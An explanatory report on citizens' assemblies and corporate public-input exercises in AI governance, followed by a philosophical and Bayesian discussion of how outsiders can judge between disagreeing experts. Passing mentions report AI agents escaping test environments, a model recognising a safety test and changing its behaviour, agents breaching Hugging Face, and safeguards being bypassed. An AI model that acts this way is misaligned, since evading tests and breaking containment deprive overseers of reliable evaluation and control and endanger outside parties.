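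Al Hleileh, who heads a company that helps governments buy products, spoke to the assembly and told Mehr Demokratie that government technologists rarely asked him the questions he got there. Members asked who is accountable when an algorithm influences a decision on a permit or a benefit, and whether the applicant would ever know. They also asked what happens to their data if someone buys the company that holds it, and whether a system could be wrong about a specific person as well as on average. A tool that is 95% accurate overall may still make most of its errors on one kind of applicant, and the overall score would not show this.

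A similar argument appeared in the journal *Nature*, in a letter replying to the computer scientist Vinay Chaudhri. Chaudhri had argued that standard exams measure AI systems badly. Some models can pass the Chartered Financial Analyst exam but do poorly on simple tasks for junior analysts, according to an extract in Briefly's *We need a new Turing test to assess AI's real-world knowledge*. Chaudhri proposed that an expert interview the model instead. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, for example, might test its knowledge of law. Such interviews would test technical proficiency, according to the letter, extracted in Briefly's *Panels of peers are needed to gauge AI's trustworthiness*, but they could make a select group of elites the judges of whether an AI tool is trustworthy. The letter's title calls for panels of peers as well as experts.

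The letter and Chaudhri's proposal are compatible because one concerns accuracy and the other concerns usefulness to the person asking. Sunstein can tell whether a model has stated eviction law correctly, which a panel of tenants can't. But the tenants would be better at noticing that the answer assumes they can afford a lawyer. Trustworthiness requires both qualities, so an overseer that consulted only one group would miss some failures.

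Users' experience is a better guide to harms they have already met than to new ones. Nobody, for example, has lived through a pandemic designed with an AI model's help. Experience is also of limited help in setting technical standards. One Snohomish group suggested that the county drop any AI system with an error rate above 15%, while others preferred 5%. Either limit would be too strict for a tool that suggests email subject lines and too lax for one that sends ambulances. The members later proposed a standing board to classify systems by risk, which handles the problem better than a single limit. Whether varied groups generally reach more accurate judgements is a separate and disputed question.

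### Whether taking part makes people accept the result

Supporters often cite Ireland, where a citizens' assembly recommended in 2017 that the country relax its near-total ban on abortion. Voters agreed in a referendum the next year by about two to one. The assembly may have helped politicians raise a subject they had long avoided, but attitudes to abortion had been changing for years, so the vote doesn't show how much the assembly influenced voters.

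The evidence from Taiwan has the same weakness. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites a claim by Audrey Tang, the former digital minister, that new digital tools and a change in values and communication raised citizens' trust from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020. Tang ran the programme herself, so she is not an independent source. Also, mass protests had shaken an unpopular president in 2014, voters replaced his party two years later, and the new government handled the pandemic unusually well in 2020. Any of these could explain much of the rise.

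A sponsor can promise too much. In France, President Macron told the 150 members of the Citizens' Convention on Climate that he would pass on their proposals "without filter". The government then dropped or weakened many of them, and in 2021 the members gave its response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. Some members in Snohomish also had doubts about how seriously the county would take them. Asking for people's advice and ignoring it may do more damage than never asking, because it gives them a specific grievance.

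Several Snohomish members said the discussions had changed their views, and a software engineer who had come to promote efficiency gave more thought to social effects. More than 800,000 other county residents did not take part in those discussions. They might trust a report by people like themselves more than one by officials, but that trust would not prove the report's recommendations were good.

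### Members with no career at stake

Hleileh was most struck that the members had "no institutional position to defend, no budget to protect" and no relationship with suppliers to maintain. This is the strongest contrast with the UN's scientific panel, which has members from Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It also addresses the worry about officials who hope for a job in the industry, since few companies would try to win over a school behavioural specialist who will return to her old job after three weekends.

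Most members of a group drawn by lottery have no career interest in its decisions, but some may. The Snohomish assembly included AI professionals and a police officer in training, and the county's AI tools include licence-plate cameras. Organisers could exclude people with a direct stake, but the group would then be less representative. The risk that private interests will sway members also grows with the body's power and the members' time in office. A company would have little reason to lobby a county's advisory assembly, but it might work hard to win over a council that could block a model worth billions of dollars.

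An assembly's organisers can influence it more easily than anyone can influence its members, because they choose the question, the speakers and the facilitators. Jessica Rhodes, a member of the Snohomish assembly who opposed AI, said that facilitators kept steering the group away from the environmental effects of data centres. The organisers answered that they had to concentrate on what the county controlled. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental proposals in their own time and eventually got them into the report as an appendix. The county executive kept its staff away to protect the assembly's independence, so members heard from AI companies but not from the employees who would have to follow the assembly's rules.

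Nothing suggests that the organisers wanted a particular result. But an AI company sponsoring an assembly on its own products could use the same choices to avoid the questions it least wants asked, without contacting any member. Choosing members by lottery protects them well against capture, but it doesn't stop a sponsor from controlling the agenda.

### What sponsors did with the public's advice

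AI companies have run the largest public participation exercises so far. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans what principles a chatbot should follow, in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people write short statements and vote on each other's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution and trained a model on it. About half of the ideas in this public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own, and the public one put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility.

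The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in a test of social stereotypes and did about as well in language and mathematics. Landemore takes this as evidence that public input can improve a model as well as make it more legitimate. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes from one comparison, run by the developer, and the two constitutions differed in wording as well as in who wrote them.

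In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it published a new constitution, written by a small internal team with input from the model and a handful of outside experts. Landemore complains that the tens of millions of people who talk to Claude had no say in it. Anthropic has the means to ask them. In 2025 it used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries within a week about how they use AI and what they hope to use it for. But the answers to these questions would also be useful to a company designing a product, and users who describe their hopes for Claude have not helped to set its limits.

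In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme gave $100,000 each to ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to build ways of collecting public views on how AI should behave. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that it had asked about 1,000 people around the world to judge its models' behaviour and had revised some of its published rules where participants disagreed with them. The public had some effect, but OpenAI decided which disagreements to act on.

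Meta's Community Forums came closer to an assembly, since participants discussed the issues with one another. They used deliberative polling, in which a representative sample answers a survey, reads balanced material, talks in small groups, questions experts and then answers the survey again. Comparing the two surveys shows how people's views change once they have learned about a subject. In 2022, nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality. Forums in 2023 and 2024 each asked more than 1,000 people about generative AI, including how open chatbots should be with users and how long companies should keep data.

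In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Alice Siu (2025), in *Let the Public Govern AI*, called the reporting a reminder that a small group often decides such rules behind closed doors. Her laboratory at Stanford University had worked with Meta on public forums, where participants gave considered answers to the questions Meta put to them. But Meta's staff settled the more disturbing question of romantic conversations with children in private. Rose, who used to work at Meta, is more positive and says that the forums have grown into a consortium of several companies.

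Public authorities have begun to hold deliberative exercises of their own. In October 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a deliberative poll on proposals in Colorado's AI law, with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* notes that researchers compared participants with control groups, which helps to separate the effect of deliberation from the effect of news events. Colorado has since repealed and replaced the law. In November 2026 an EU panel of about 150 people chosen by lottery gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on strengthening democracy, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. AI was one of many topics, and the Commission said only that the proposals would inform its work.

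| Exercise | Participants | Method | What the sponsor did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Wrote and voted on principles online | Adopted one principle, then wrote the 2026 constitution internally |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants | Built ways to collect public views | Ran a survey in 2025 and revised some rules |
| Meta, 2022–24 | Nearly 6,500 people, then over 1,000 in each of two AI forums | Online deliberation in small groups | Continued through an industry consortium |
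| Snohomish County, 2026 | 29 residents | Assembly over three weekends | Recognised the report, with no sign yet of adoption |
| European Commission, 2026 | About 150 EU citizens | Panel with three sessions | Said the proposals would inform its work |

None of these sponsors appears to have committed in advance to adopting the public's recommendations. The exercises show that ordinary people can discuss AI sensibly and produce usable proposals, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a developer would obey an assembly that told it to do something expensive.

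### An assembly as a witness

The most ambitious proposal would have citizens help to slow the race between developers. Landemore and Tang (2026) begin *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* by observing that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in September that the frontier should advance more slowly, but neither could safely slow down alone. A race between the United States and China underlies the one between companies and gives American companies their best argument against binding rules.

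People often describe the race to build AI as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by defecting whatever the other does. Landemore and Tang think it is closer to a stag hunt, a game based on a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. Every hunter would rather share the stag, but one who expects the others to leave will go after a hare. In the AI race, the stag is a slowdown long enough to make the technology safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

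The table illustrates why trust matters so much in this game. Its numbers are invented and give the value of each outcome to one developer with a single rival.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Developer races | 3 | 3 |

If the developer thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3, so it should slow down only if *p* is above three-quarters. If there are four rivals who decide independently and must all cooperate, it would need to be about 93% sure of each (0.93^4 ≈ 0.75), so modest doubt about each one is enough to start a race that nobody wants.

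The players therefore need assurance more than a world government to coerce them. Landemore and Tang say assurance requires verification and a witness whom all parties believe. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could supply some of the verification. But the companies would engage these evaluators and set the risk thresholds they apply, so a rival company, let alone a rival government, would have little reason to believe them. Landemore and Tang want the witness to be a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both frontier developers and national governments.

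The argument depends on the payoffs. If racing while a rival slows down were worth 5 instead of 3, because the winner could dominate the world economy or its military rivals, the developer would do better to race whatever it expected the rival to do. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, which no witness could solve by reassurance alone. Landemore and Tang reply, in effect, that a lead is worth less than it seems if the technology might ruin everyone, including the leader. A government that thinks this danger is remote will not share their estimate.

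An assembly would also be an odd choice for part of the witness's job, because citizens would have to rely on technical inspectors to answer factual questions, such as whether a developer has secretly trained a larger model. They could more usefully judge whether the agreed limits were fair, or whether a company's excuse for missing a deadline was acceptable. Even then, a lottery to choose members in China would need the Chinese government's permission, and the US government might doubt that those members could speak freely. An assembly that both governments believed would be very valuable, but its independence would be hardest to establish in the countries that matter most.

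In the earlier essay, Landemore had proposed a faster process, in which AI companies would first use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people and draft a global constitution for AI within months. Online discussions between people would then correct the draft, and citizens' assemblies around the world would feed into a global assembly that could replace the draft. She expects the result to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce, although governments that flout it damage their reputations.

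She is frank about the problems. Chatbot users are not a fair sample of humanity, and an investigation by The Economist found that the values of 25 leading models were often more extreme than the average person's in the 88 countries it compared them with. Using a model to summarise the world's opinions might skew the summary towards the model's values. The plan would also put developers in charge of the opening stage, although her September proposal depends on independence from them. A sceptical rival could reasonably ask who had designed the chatbots' questions.

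### A council for constitutions and a citizens' track

Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a smaller plan with a more definite source of power. A People's AI Constitution Council would have 100 Americans, picked by lottery for two-year terms. After a three-month briefing, they would choose three constitutions for AI models from entries by developers, research organisations and any member of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures. A developer that wanted federal contracts would have to train a model on one of the three. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, would analyse the entries and could call the council back if models changed.

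Frazier would ask citizens a question about values, which they can answer, and leave the drafting to people with more experience. Developers could ignore the council only by giving up government business, so it would have more leverage than any consultation held so far.

The proposal's weaknesses are in the arrangements around the vote. Experts in government and industry would compile the training material, and the developers would write many of the entries. Each developer could also pick whichever of the three winning constitutions constrained it least. Two-year terms would give members time to learn, but also give lobbyists time to influence them. The council would represent only Americans, though companies would probably sell models trained on its constitutions in other countries too.

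The proposed citizens' track at the United Nations would have a wider membership but much less power. Connected by Data's *A Citizens' Track on AI Governance* sets out a plan to make community assemblies and a global deliberation central to international talks on AI. The plan's supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the organisers of a Global Citizens' Assembly. They sent recommendations for the next UN dialogue in July and spent September designing a toolkit that communities could use to hold assemblies. Diplomats could ignore the results, because the dialogue cannot bind governments. The track may be most useful for raising harms that delegations from capital cities would not otherwise hear about.

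### The critics

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes the whole movement in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023). He denies that most uses of AI need special democratic approval, and points out that legislatures, courts and agencies already govern them. He adds that participation takes time and money, which some people can spare more easily than others, and that participants may focus on the most visible moral problems and overlook the rest. He would rather make the agencies that carry out public decisions more democratic.

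His point about resources is serious. Snohomish paid its members about $12.50 an hour, which was below the state's minimum wage but more than most public meetings pay. His charge of redundancy applies less well to frontier AI, because a new form of participation doesn't duplicate anything when existing institutions leave the principles of a widely used model to its developer. But his objection is still a reason to attach assemblies to existing bodies that can act on their advice, as Snohomish did, before setting up new ones beside them.

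Mona Sloane and her co-authors worry more about abuse than waste. *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2022) warns of "participation-washing", in which a company involves people to make a project look fair without giving them any power over it. The paper distinguishes three kinds of participation: work, such as labelling the images that train a system; brief consultation; and long-term partnership that aims at justice. By this standard, most of the companies' exercises were consultations. A simple test of participants' power is whether they could have stopped anything, and at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta they could not.

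AI may make it easier to fake public participation. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, an essay collection from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, includes a criticism of simulations in which algorithms stand in for citizens. A company could generate the opinions of a million imaginary users overnight without hearing from anyone affected. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that researchers concentrate too much on temporary assemblies and should study the lasting groups through which people act together. The Snohomish members exchanged phone numbers and went home, whereas a trade union can still press an employer a year after a meeting.

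A common practical objection is that public participation is slow. In Snohomish, about a year passed between the council's vote and the final report. At the rate cited by the UN panel, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would double two or three times in that period. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* treats the delay as partly a merit, because it gives people time to consider safety and reach an outcome that others can accept. That reply works for a rule about how much risk to tolerate, since people's values change more slowly than models do, but not for an emergency.

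The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how decisions might be divided between experts and citizens. Engineers were better suited than a citizens' assembly to work out how OpenAI's agents had got in, because the work was urgent and relied on logs that might have helped someone repeat the attack. Nor could citizens have met in time to choose the response. But they could have decided long before how much danger to outsiders a company may create when it tests its models' hacking skills, and when officials may order it to stop. Officials could then have acted at once within limits that the public had helped to set. Another assembly could later have judged whether the company and the officials had kept to those limits.

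This division of work also answers much of the objection that AI is too difficult for lay people. Jurors can decide a murder trial without being pathologists, because they can hear a pathologist's evidence and consider whether it proves guilt. An assembly's members would still depend on experts, and if the experts disagreed about the size of a risk, the members would need some way to decide whom to believe.

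### Whom the public says it trusts

Surveys give participation only indirect support. Rose reports that nearly eight in ten Americans consider it urgent for the government to regulate AI. But in one survey he cites, Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to set the guardrails. Democrats and independents had especially little trust in the government, which he attributes to Republican control of Washington. If he is right, some respondents were judging the current president more than government in general, and their answers could reverse after an election.

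The Pew Research Center found a similar lack of confidence in 2025. In the United States, 62% of adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none in companies to develop it responsibly. In a separate survey, most AI experts were also doubtful about both. Across 25 countries, a median of 55% trusted their own government to regulate AI, 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. An overseer run by the American or Chinese government would therefore start without the trust of most people in many other countries.

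Polls can't settle who should regulate AI, as Frazier (2026) observes in his introduction to an interview with Tang in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*. People choose quickly from a list somebody else wrote, and "independent experts" is an attractive answer when nobody has to name the experts. The Snohomish members, who had about 40 hours to think about a similar question, asked the county for a permanent oversight board that would include independent technical experts, community members and county employees.

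## How an outsider can judge between experts who disagree

An assembly or legislature that wants independent experts on a board must choose among candidates who may contradict one another. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, for instance, signed October's open letter on containing AI systems with advanced hacking skills, while Yann LeCun sees the recent incidents as mainly engineering failures. A legislator voting on a bill about such systems can't repeat their research, so she must decide whom to believe without knowing enough to check either side.

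### Goldman's problem

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman calls an outsider's choice between disagreeing experts the novice/two-expert problem. The novice either has no opinions about the subject or doesn't trust her own opinions enough to judge the experts by them, and she can't become an expert before she has to decide. Experts can judge one another more easily because a virologist, for example, can compare a colleague's claims with what she already knows about viruses. The problem is at least as old as Plato, whose Socrates wonders whether a man could tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

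Goldman defines an expert as someone who holds many more true beliefs about a subject than most people do and has the skill to answer new questions about it correctly. If two AI researchers give opposite answers to the main questions in their field, at least one of them fails to meet this definition, though both may know the literature thoroughly. Degrees and job titles mostly show that someone knows the literature, so a legislator can't use them to tell which researcher is right.

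When two experts contradict each other, a novice needs a reason to believe one over the other. Some philosophers hold that people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason not to, but that principle does not favor either expert. Goldman rejects the philosopher John Hardwig's conclusion that a layperson's reliance on an expert is always blind. He argues that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have reasons to think those reasons are good. In the same way, a juror who did not see a crime can find out whether each eyewitness was there and had good eyesight. A novice has five similar kinds of evidence about experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, their credentials, their interests and their track records.

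### How each side answers the other

Much of what experts say in support of their views is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice can't tell whether it is true. For most legislators, a claim that a model recognised a safety test and changed its behaviour is esoteric. Other statements are exoteric, meaning that anyone can check them, such as a claim that a company published its test results before it released the model. If a journalist finds that an expert got several exoteric statements wrong, the journalist has a reason to doubt the expert's other claims.

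Novices can also learn from the course of a debate. If one expert rebuts all of her opponent's evidence and he never answers hers, Goldman thinks this is some evidence that she knows the subject better. A legislator could ask Bengio and LeCun for written statements, have each reply to the other, and list the points that went unanswered. LeCun would have to explain why better engineering would also contain much more capable agents, and Bengio how much today's escapes from test environments reveal about systems that nobody has built.

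Speed and polish are worse evidence because a coach can teach them. Goldman mentions the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is especially untrustworthy where there is a lucrative market for it, as there is among expert witnesses. AI companies can afford the best coaching, so written exchanges over several weeks are safer than a televised debate. Even in writing, a novice can see that an expert replied but not whether the reply was good. An expert may also leave an objection unanswered, either because they can't answer it or because it is too weak to be worth answering.

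### Counting experts who copy each other

A legislator who can't follow the arguments may prefer to count how many experts are on each side. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows when this works. Let H be the hypothesis that a new model can break into a power company's network without human help, and let E be the evidence, in this case what the experts say:

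P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not-H) × P(not-H)]

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose the legislator initially thinks H is equally likely to be true or false, and each expert is right 80% of the time. If one expert asserts H, its probability rises to 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5), or 80%. Three experts judging independently would all assert H with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 if it is true and 0.2³ = 0.008 if it is false, so if they all assert it, the probability of H rises to 0.512 / 0.520, or about 98%. But if two of the three merely repeat the first, their assertions add no evidence, and the probability stays at 80%.

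Odds are often easier to work with. Each independent expert who asserts H multiplies the odds of H by 0.8 / 0.2, or 4.

| Opinions in favour of H | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Two, one of whom repeats the other half the time and otherwise judges alone | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Two independent experts | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Three independent experts | 64 to 1 | 98% |
| Three, two of whom always repeat the first | 4 to 1 | 80% |

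A large group of experts can deserve less weight than a small one if most of its members are repeating someone else's judgment. Suppose ten experts assert the claim H, but nine of them are repeating the tenth, while two others have run separate tests and deny it. If H starts at even odds and each independent judgment shifts those odds by a factor of 4, the ten together multiply the odds by 4 and the two divide them by 16, so the probability of H falls from 50% to 20%.

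Independence here doesn't mean that experts rarely agree. Good experts will often agree because they have found the same truth. What matters is whether a second expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when he is wrong. In Goldman's notation, where X(H) means that expert X believes H, Y's agreement adds something only if

P(Y(H) | X(H) & H) > P(Y(H) | X(H) & not-H)

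If the two sides are equal, he calls Y a "non-discriminating reflector" of X. Y need not copy X every time. If Y goes along with X on 40% of questions, but no more often when X is right than when X is wrong, Y's agreement is still worthless as evidence.

A journalist can investigate whether experts reached the same view independently by asking each how she arrived at it. One expert's agreement with another counts for more if she ran her own experiment, or if she looked for flaws in the other's reasoning and found none. Without such evidence, it is risky to assume independence, because people in one field are often influenced by the same colleagues. In AI, dozens of researchers may cite the same measurement of how long a task AI agents can complete, so an error in that measurement would affect all their conclusions.

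### Coady and Lackey on dependent agreement

In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady (2006) accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but he denies the general principle that agreement among experts adds no evidence when their opinions are not independent. He argues that Goldman's formal proof rests on an illegitimate assumption, and he defends counting experts, with qualifications. In a review of Coady's work, Alexandra (2014) discusses climate change as a case where laypeople should perhaps accept a view because a large majority of climate scientists hold it.

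Jennifer Lackey took the criticism further in 2013. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* explains her argument with a logic exam in which Beth works out an answer and Chad copies it. If Chad first checked Beth's reasoning, or at least satisfied himself that she is good at logic, their shared answer is more credible than Beth's alone. Lackey calls this kind of reliance autonomous dependence. She agrees that Chad's answer adds nothing if he copied blindly, but says his irrationality is enough to explain why, so no special rule about dependence is needed.

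A follower who chooses whom to follow can add a lot of evidence. Suppose an expert is equally likely to be good or bad, and that good experts are right 90% of the time and bad ones half the time. His opinion alone is 70% likely to be correct. Now suppose that a second researcher, who has never studied the question herself, endorses 80% of good experts and 20% of bad ones. If she endorses this one, the chance that he is good rises from 50% to 80%, and the chance that his opinion is correct rises to 82% (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5). This result is consistent with Goldman's inequality, because she is more likely to follow him when he is right than when he is wrong. But it shows that a legislator can't dismiss an opinion just because its holder relied on someone else.

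Barnett replies to Lackey with a case in which nobody is irrational. Dawn judges a chicken's sex by its head movements, while millions of other people judge it by its strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies either. When Dawn judges a chicken female and the millions judge it male, an onlooker should think male and female equally likely, because the millions have all used the same method. Barnett concludes that a further opinion adds nothing if the onlooker could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions she already had. By this standard, results from five laboratories that run the same automated test on the same model deserve little more weight than results from one, except as a check against mistakes in running the test.

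Coady grants that there is some truth behind Goldman's principle and illustrates it with economists' work on information cascades. In a cascade, people announce their views in turn, after hearing the earlier ones. Suppose each researcher has private evidence that is right 80% of the time, and the first two both assert H. A third whose own evidence points the other way should still assert H, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Everyone after her is in the same position, so a thousand researchers may agree on the strength of two judgements. Each of them is reasoning sensibly, but an outsider should be only 94% confident in H, as if just two had spoken. The same problem arises for theorems that favour majority voting.

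### Credentials

Credentials are another form of agreement. Goldman says that a university or professional body certifies people who have learnt the methods it considers sound and the facts it considers basic. The people it certifies may therefore share its mistakes. He cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who found that mental-health practitioners had impressive credentials but that the evidence for their expertise was poor.

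Credentials can help a legislator exclude people who have never studied AI, but they are much less useful for choosing among people who have. LeCun, Hinton and Bengio shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, which doesn't make any of them an authority on viruses or labour markets. A legislator can also ask other experts to rate the candidates, but unless those experts are neutral, a legislator who doesn't know whether to believe Bengio or LeCun won't know which of their supporters to believe either.

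### Interests and biases

An expert's interests are among the easier things for an outsider to investigate. Goldman cites a 1999 study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the analyses funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of the gap may be because companies funded analyses of drugs that already looked promising. Even so, it gives a reader who knows nothing about cancer a good reason to check who funded an analysis.

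A journalist can ask who pays an AI expert's salary and provides her computing power, whether she owns shares, and where she hopes to work next. A statement that goes against the speaker's interests deserves more weight than one that serves them. Suppose a company scientist always calls a safe model safe, but also calls a dangerous one safe 80% of the time. If the journalist starts with even odds that a model is safe, hearing him call it safe raises the probability only to 56% (1 / 1.8). If he calls it dangerous, the journalist can be certain that it is.

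Real cases are harder to judge because it isn't always clear what an expert has to gain. A warning that a model is dangerously powerful may also advertise the model. Safety organisations may depend on donors who fear a catastrophe. If both experts have something to gain, their interests may not help the legislator choose between them. Goldman worries even more about biases that affect a whole field, whose members may exaggerate the strength of their evidence to win funding. Novices will struggle to detect such a bias because every expert they consult may share it.

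Experts who are independent of industry still make ordinary errors of judgement. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi cites evidence that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices. He also argues that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgements. That conclusion is too sweeping for settled engineering questions, where experts plainly do better, but many forecasts about AI are judgements under uncertainty.

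### The regress of vouching

Relying on other experts' appraisals leads to a regress. If a committee vouches for a scientist, the legislator needs a reason to trust the committee, and if a university vouches for the committee's members, she needs a reason to trust the university. The chain can go on forever, stop at someone she trusts without a reason, or circle back when experts vouch for one another. Mutual vouching doesn't by itself establish expertise, since astrologers can also vouch for one another.

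Goldman ends the regress with track records, which he considers perhaps the best evidence a novice can have. A novice can check some answers that she couldn't have worked out herself, because a statement that is esoteric today, meaning only experts can judge it, may become exoteric later. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether there is one. A novice who sees an astronomer get several such predictions right can infer, without learning any astronomy, that the astronomer knows something she doesn't.

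The same method works for repairs and cures. A car owner who can't choose the right repair can still tell that the engine now starts. These successes are unlikely to be luck because so many wrong answers were available. Yes-or-no forecasts are easier to guess. If 1,000 people toss a coin to answer ten such questions, about one of them will get all ten right, and journalists will want to interview that person. An AI forecaster who names a capability and a date therefore gives outsiders better evidence than one who predicts "rapid progress".

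A good track record can be a reason to follow an authority as well as to believe an expert. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, discusses the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do. People don't need to understand its reasoning if they can assess its record. Rost points out that Raz limits this to cases where people can still judge the results. If AI systems become far more capable than humans, people might be unable to judge the results of any system they put in charge.

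Some AI experts can demonstrate their skill now. A security researcher who claims she can get past a model's safeguards can do it in front of a parliamentary committee, whose members will see the model give an answer its developer had promised it would refuse. Success shows that she is good at breaking safeguards, but it is little evidence that she can predict a loss of control in five years. Nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes, and by the time anyone had one, it would be too late to use it.

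Once novices have verified a few experts, Goldman would let them extend some trust to the people those experts train or recommend. Those direct checks stop the regress, but the evidence weakens with each step away from them. If each recommendation is 90% reliable and a single bad one makes the whole chain fail, a chain of four is only about 66% reliable (0.9⁴). A legislator should therefore prefer an expert whose own work she can check to one recommended by a colleague of a colleague.

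### Anderson's criteria without a consensus

In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011) is more optimistic than Goldman. She thinks that anyone with a high-school education and access to the web can judge which scientists to trust, and that democracy can therefore rely on science without handing power to scientists. In her method, laypeople assess scientists' expertise, honesty and "epistemic responsibility", which means answering to other researchers for one's claims, and then check whether the trustworthy experts agree.

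Anderson ranks expertise on eight levels. Laypeople are at the bottom, followed by people with only a first degree in science or a professional degree in a distant applied field, then scientists with doctorates in other fields, then those with doctorates in the field itself. Active researchers rank higher, and leaders of the field, such as winners of major prizes, are at the top. Signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest, misleading statistics and repeated misrepresentation of opponents. Signs of irresponsibility include withholding data without good reason, taking claims to the press before other experts have seen them, and repeating a claim after someone has refuted it.

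She illustrates the last of these with a dispute about evolution. A denier says that no fossils show a transition between species, and a palaeontologist lists a series leading from a four-legged land animal to the modern whale. If the denier just repeats his claim, a layperson can see that he is not taking part in a rational discussion. If he answers that two of the animals were reptiles, he passes this test although he is wrong. A layperson can therefore use the test to identify people who ignore counterarguments, but not those who respond to them with false claims.

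Anderson tries out her method on climate change, using only what a reader could find through a simple web search, and gets a clear answer. One survey of published papers found that 75% endorsed or assumed the view that humans are causing climate change, 25% took no position and none rejected it. The remaining sceptics had either not submitted their views to peer review or failed it.

AI is a much harder case. Bengio and LeCun are both at the top of the scale, so an outsider can't use it to choose between them. It is also unclear which field's expertise should count, since the danger from a hacking agent depends on computer security and corporate management as well as machine learning. The test for conflicts of interest would cast doubt on much of the profession. Developers often publish their own safety results without peer review and may have good reasons to withhold dangerous details, so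 an outsider must either take their word or discard evidence that nobody else can supply.

Anderson advises suspending judgement on questions without a consensus. She argues that disagreement at the frontier of a science is normal and even useful, because researchers with different methods check one another's biases. Applying this advice to AI depends largely on dividing the question into separate claims. Experts might agree that current agents can escape a badly built test environment but disagree widely about whether future ones will escape human control. A legislator can then accept the first claim and suspend judgement on the second. To do this, the legislator needs reports that show where experts disagree, and the Swedish researchers who criticised the UN panel complained that its report did not.

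Anderson acknowledges that people often fail to use the abilities she credits them with. She blames irresponsible media, social circles divided by party, and "cultural cognition", a tendency to judge risks by one's values and distrust experts whose findings are inconvenient. A legislator is at least as exposed to these pressures as anyone else, particularly if her party has already taken a position on AI regulation.

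### When indicators decide appointments

Any of these signs may stop working once people can use it to win a seat on a panel. Suppose that 80% of able candidates and 20% of weak ones have published a certain number of papers. A selector who starts with even odds can be 80% confident that a candidate with that many papers is able. Once weak candidates learn that selectors count papers, they will publish more. If 60% of them reach the number, the selector's confidence in a candidate with the same number of papers should fall to 57% (0.8 / 1.4).

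Other indicators can be gamed in similar ways. Companies can fund several institutes that reach the same conclusion, so that it appears to have wide support. A candidate can sell her shares a week before she declares her interests, or make dozens of vague predictions and publicise the successful ones. O'Neill observes that untrustworthy people must hide their untrustworthiness, and they can learn what to hide from a published list of criteria.

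Secret criteria would be harder to game but would make favouritism easier. The United States has already complained that the UN chose its AI panel in a "nontransparent way". It would be better to publish the criteria and use evidence that is hard to fake. For example, selectors could ask candidates to forecast the results of tests not yet run, then compare all the forecasts with the results. A weak candidate couldn't pass through coaching alone, and the easiest way to do well would be to understand the subject. Candidates with inside information about a model would still have an advantage, so selectors would have to choose the tests carefully.

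### Acting before the experts agree

Despite these difficulties, evidence about experts can be useful without identifying the right one with certainty. If it raises a legislator's chance of choosing the right expert from 50% to 70%, she will make fewer mistakes over a career than a colleague who tosses a coin. That is a reason not to give up on experts altogether, or to adopt what the Reuters Institute (2026), in a paper for journalists, calls epistemic nihilism, the view that no source of knowledge can be trusted.

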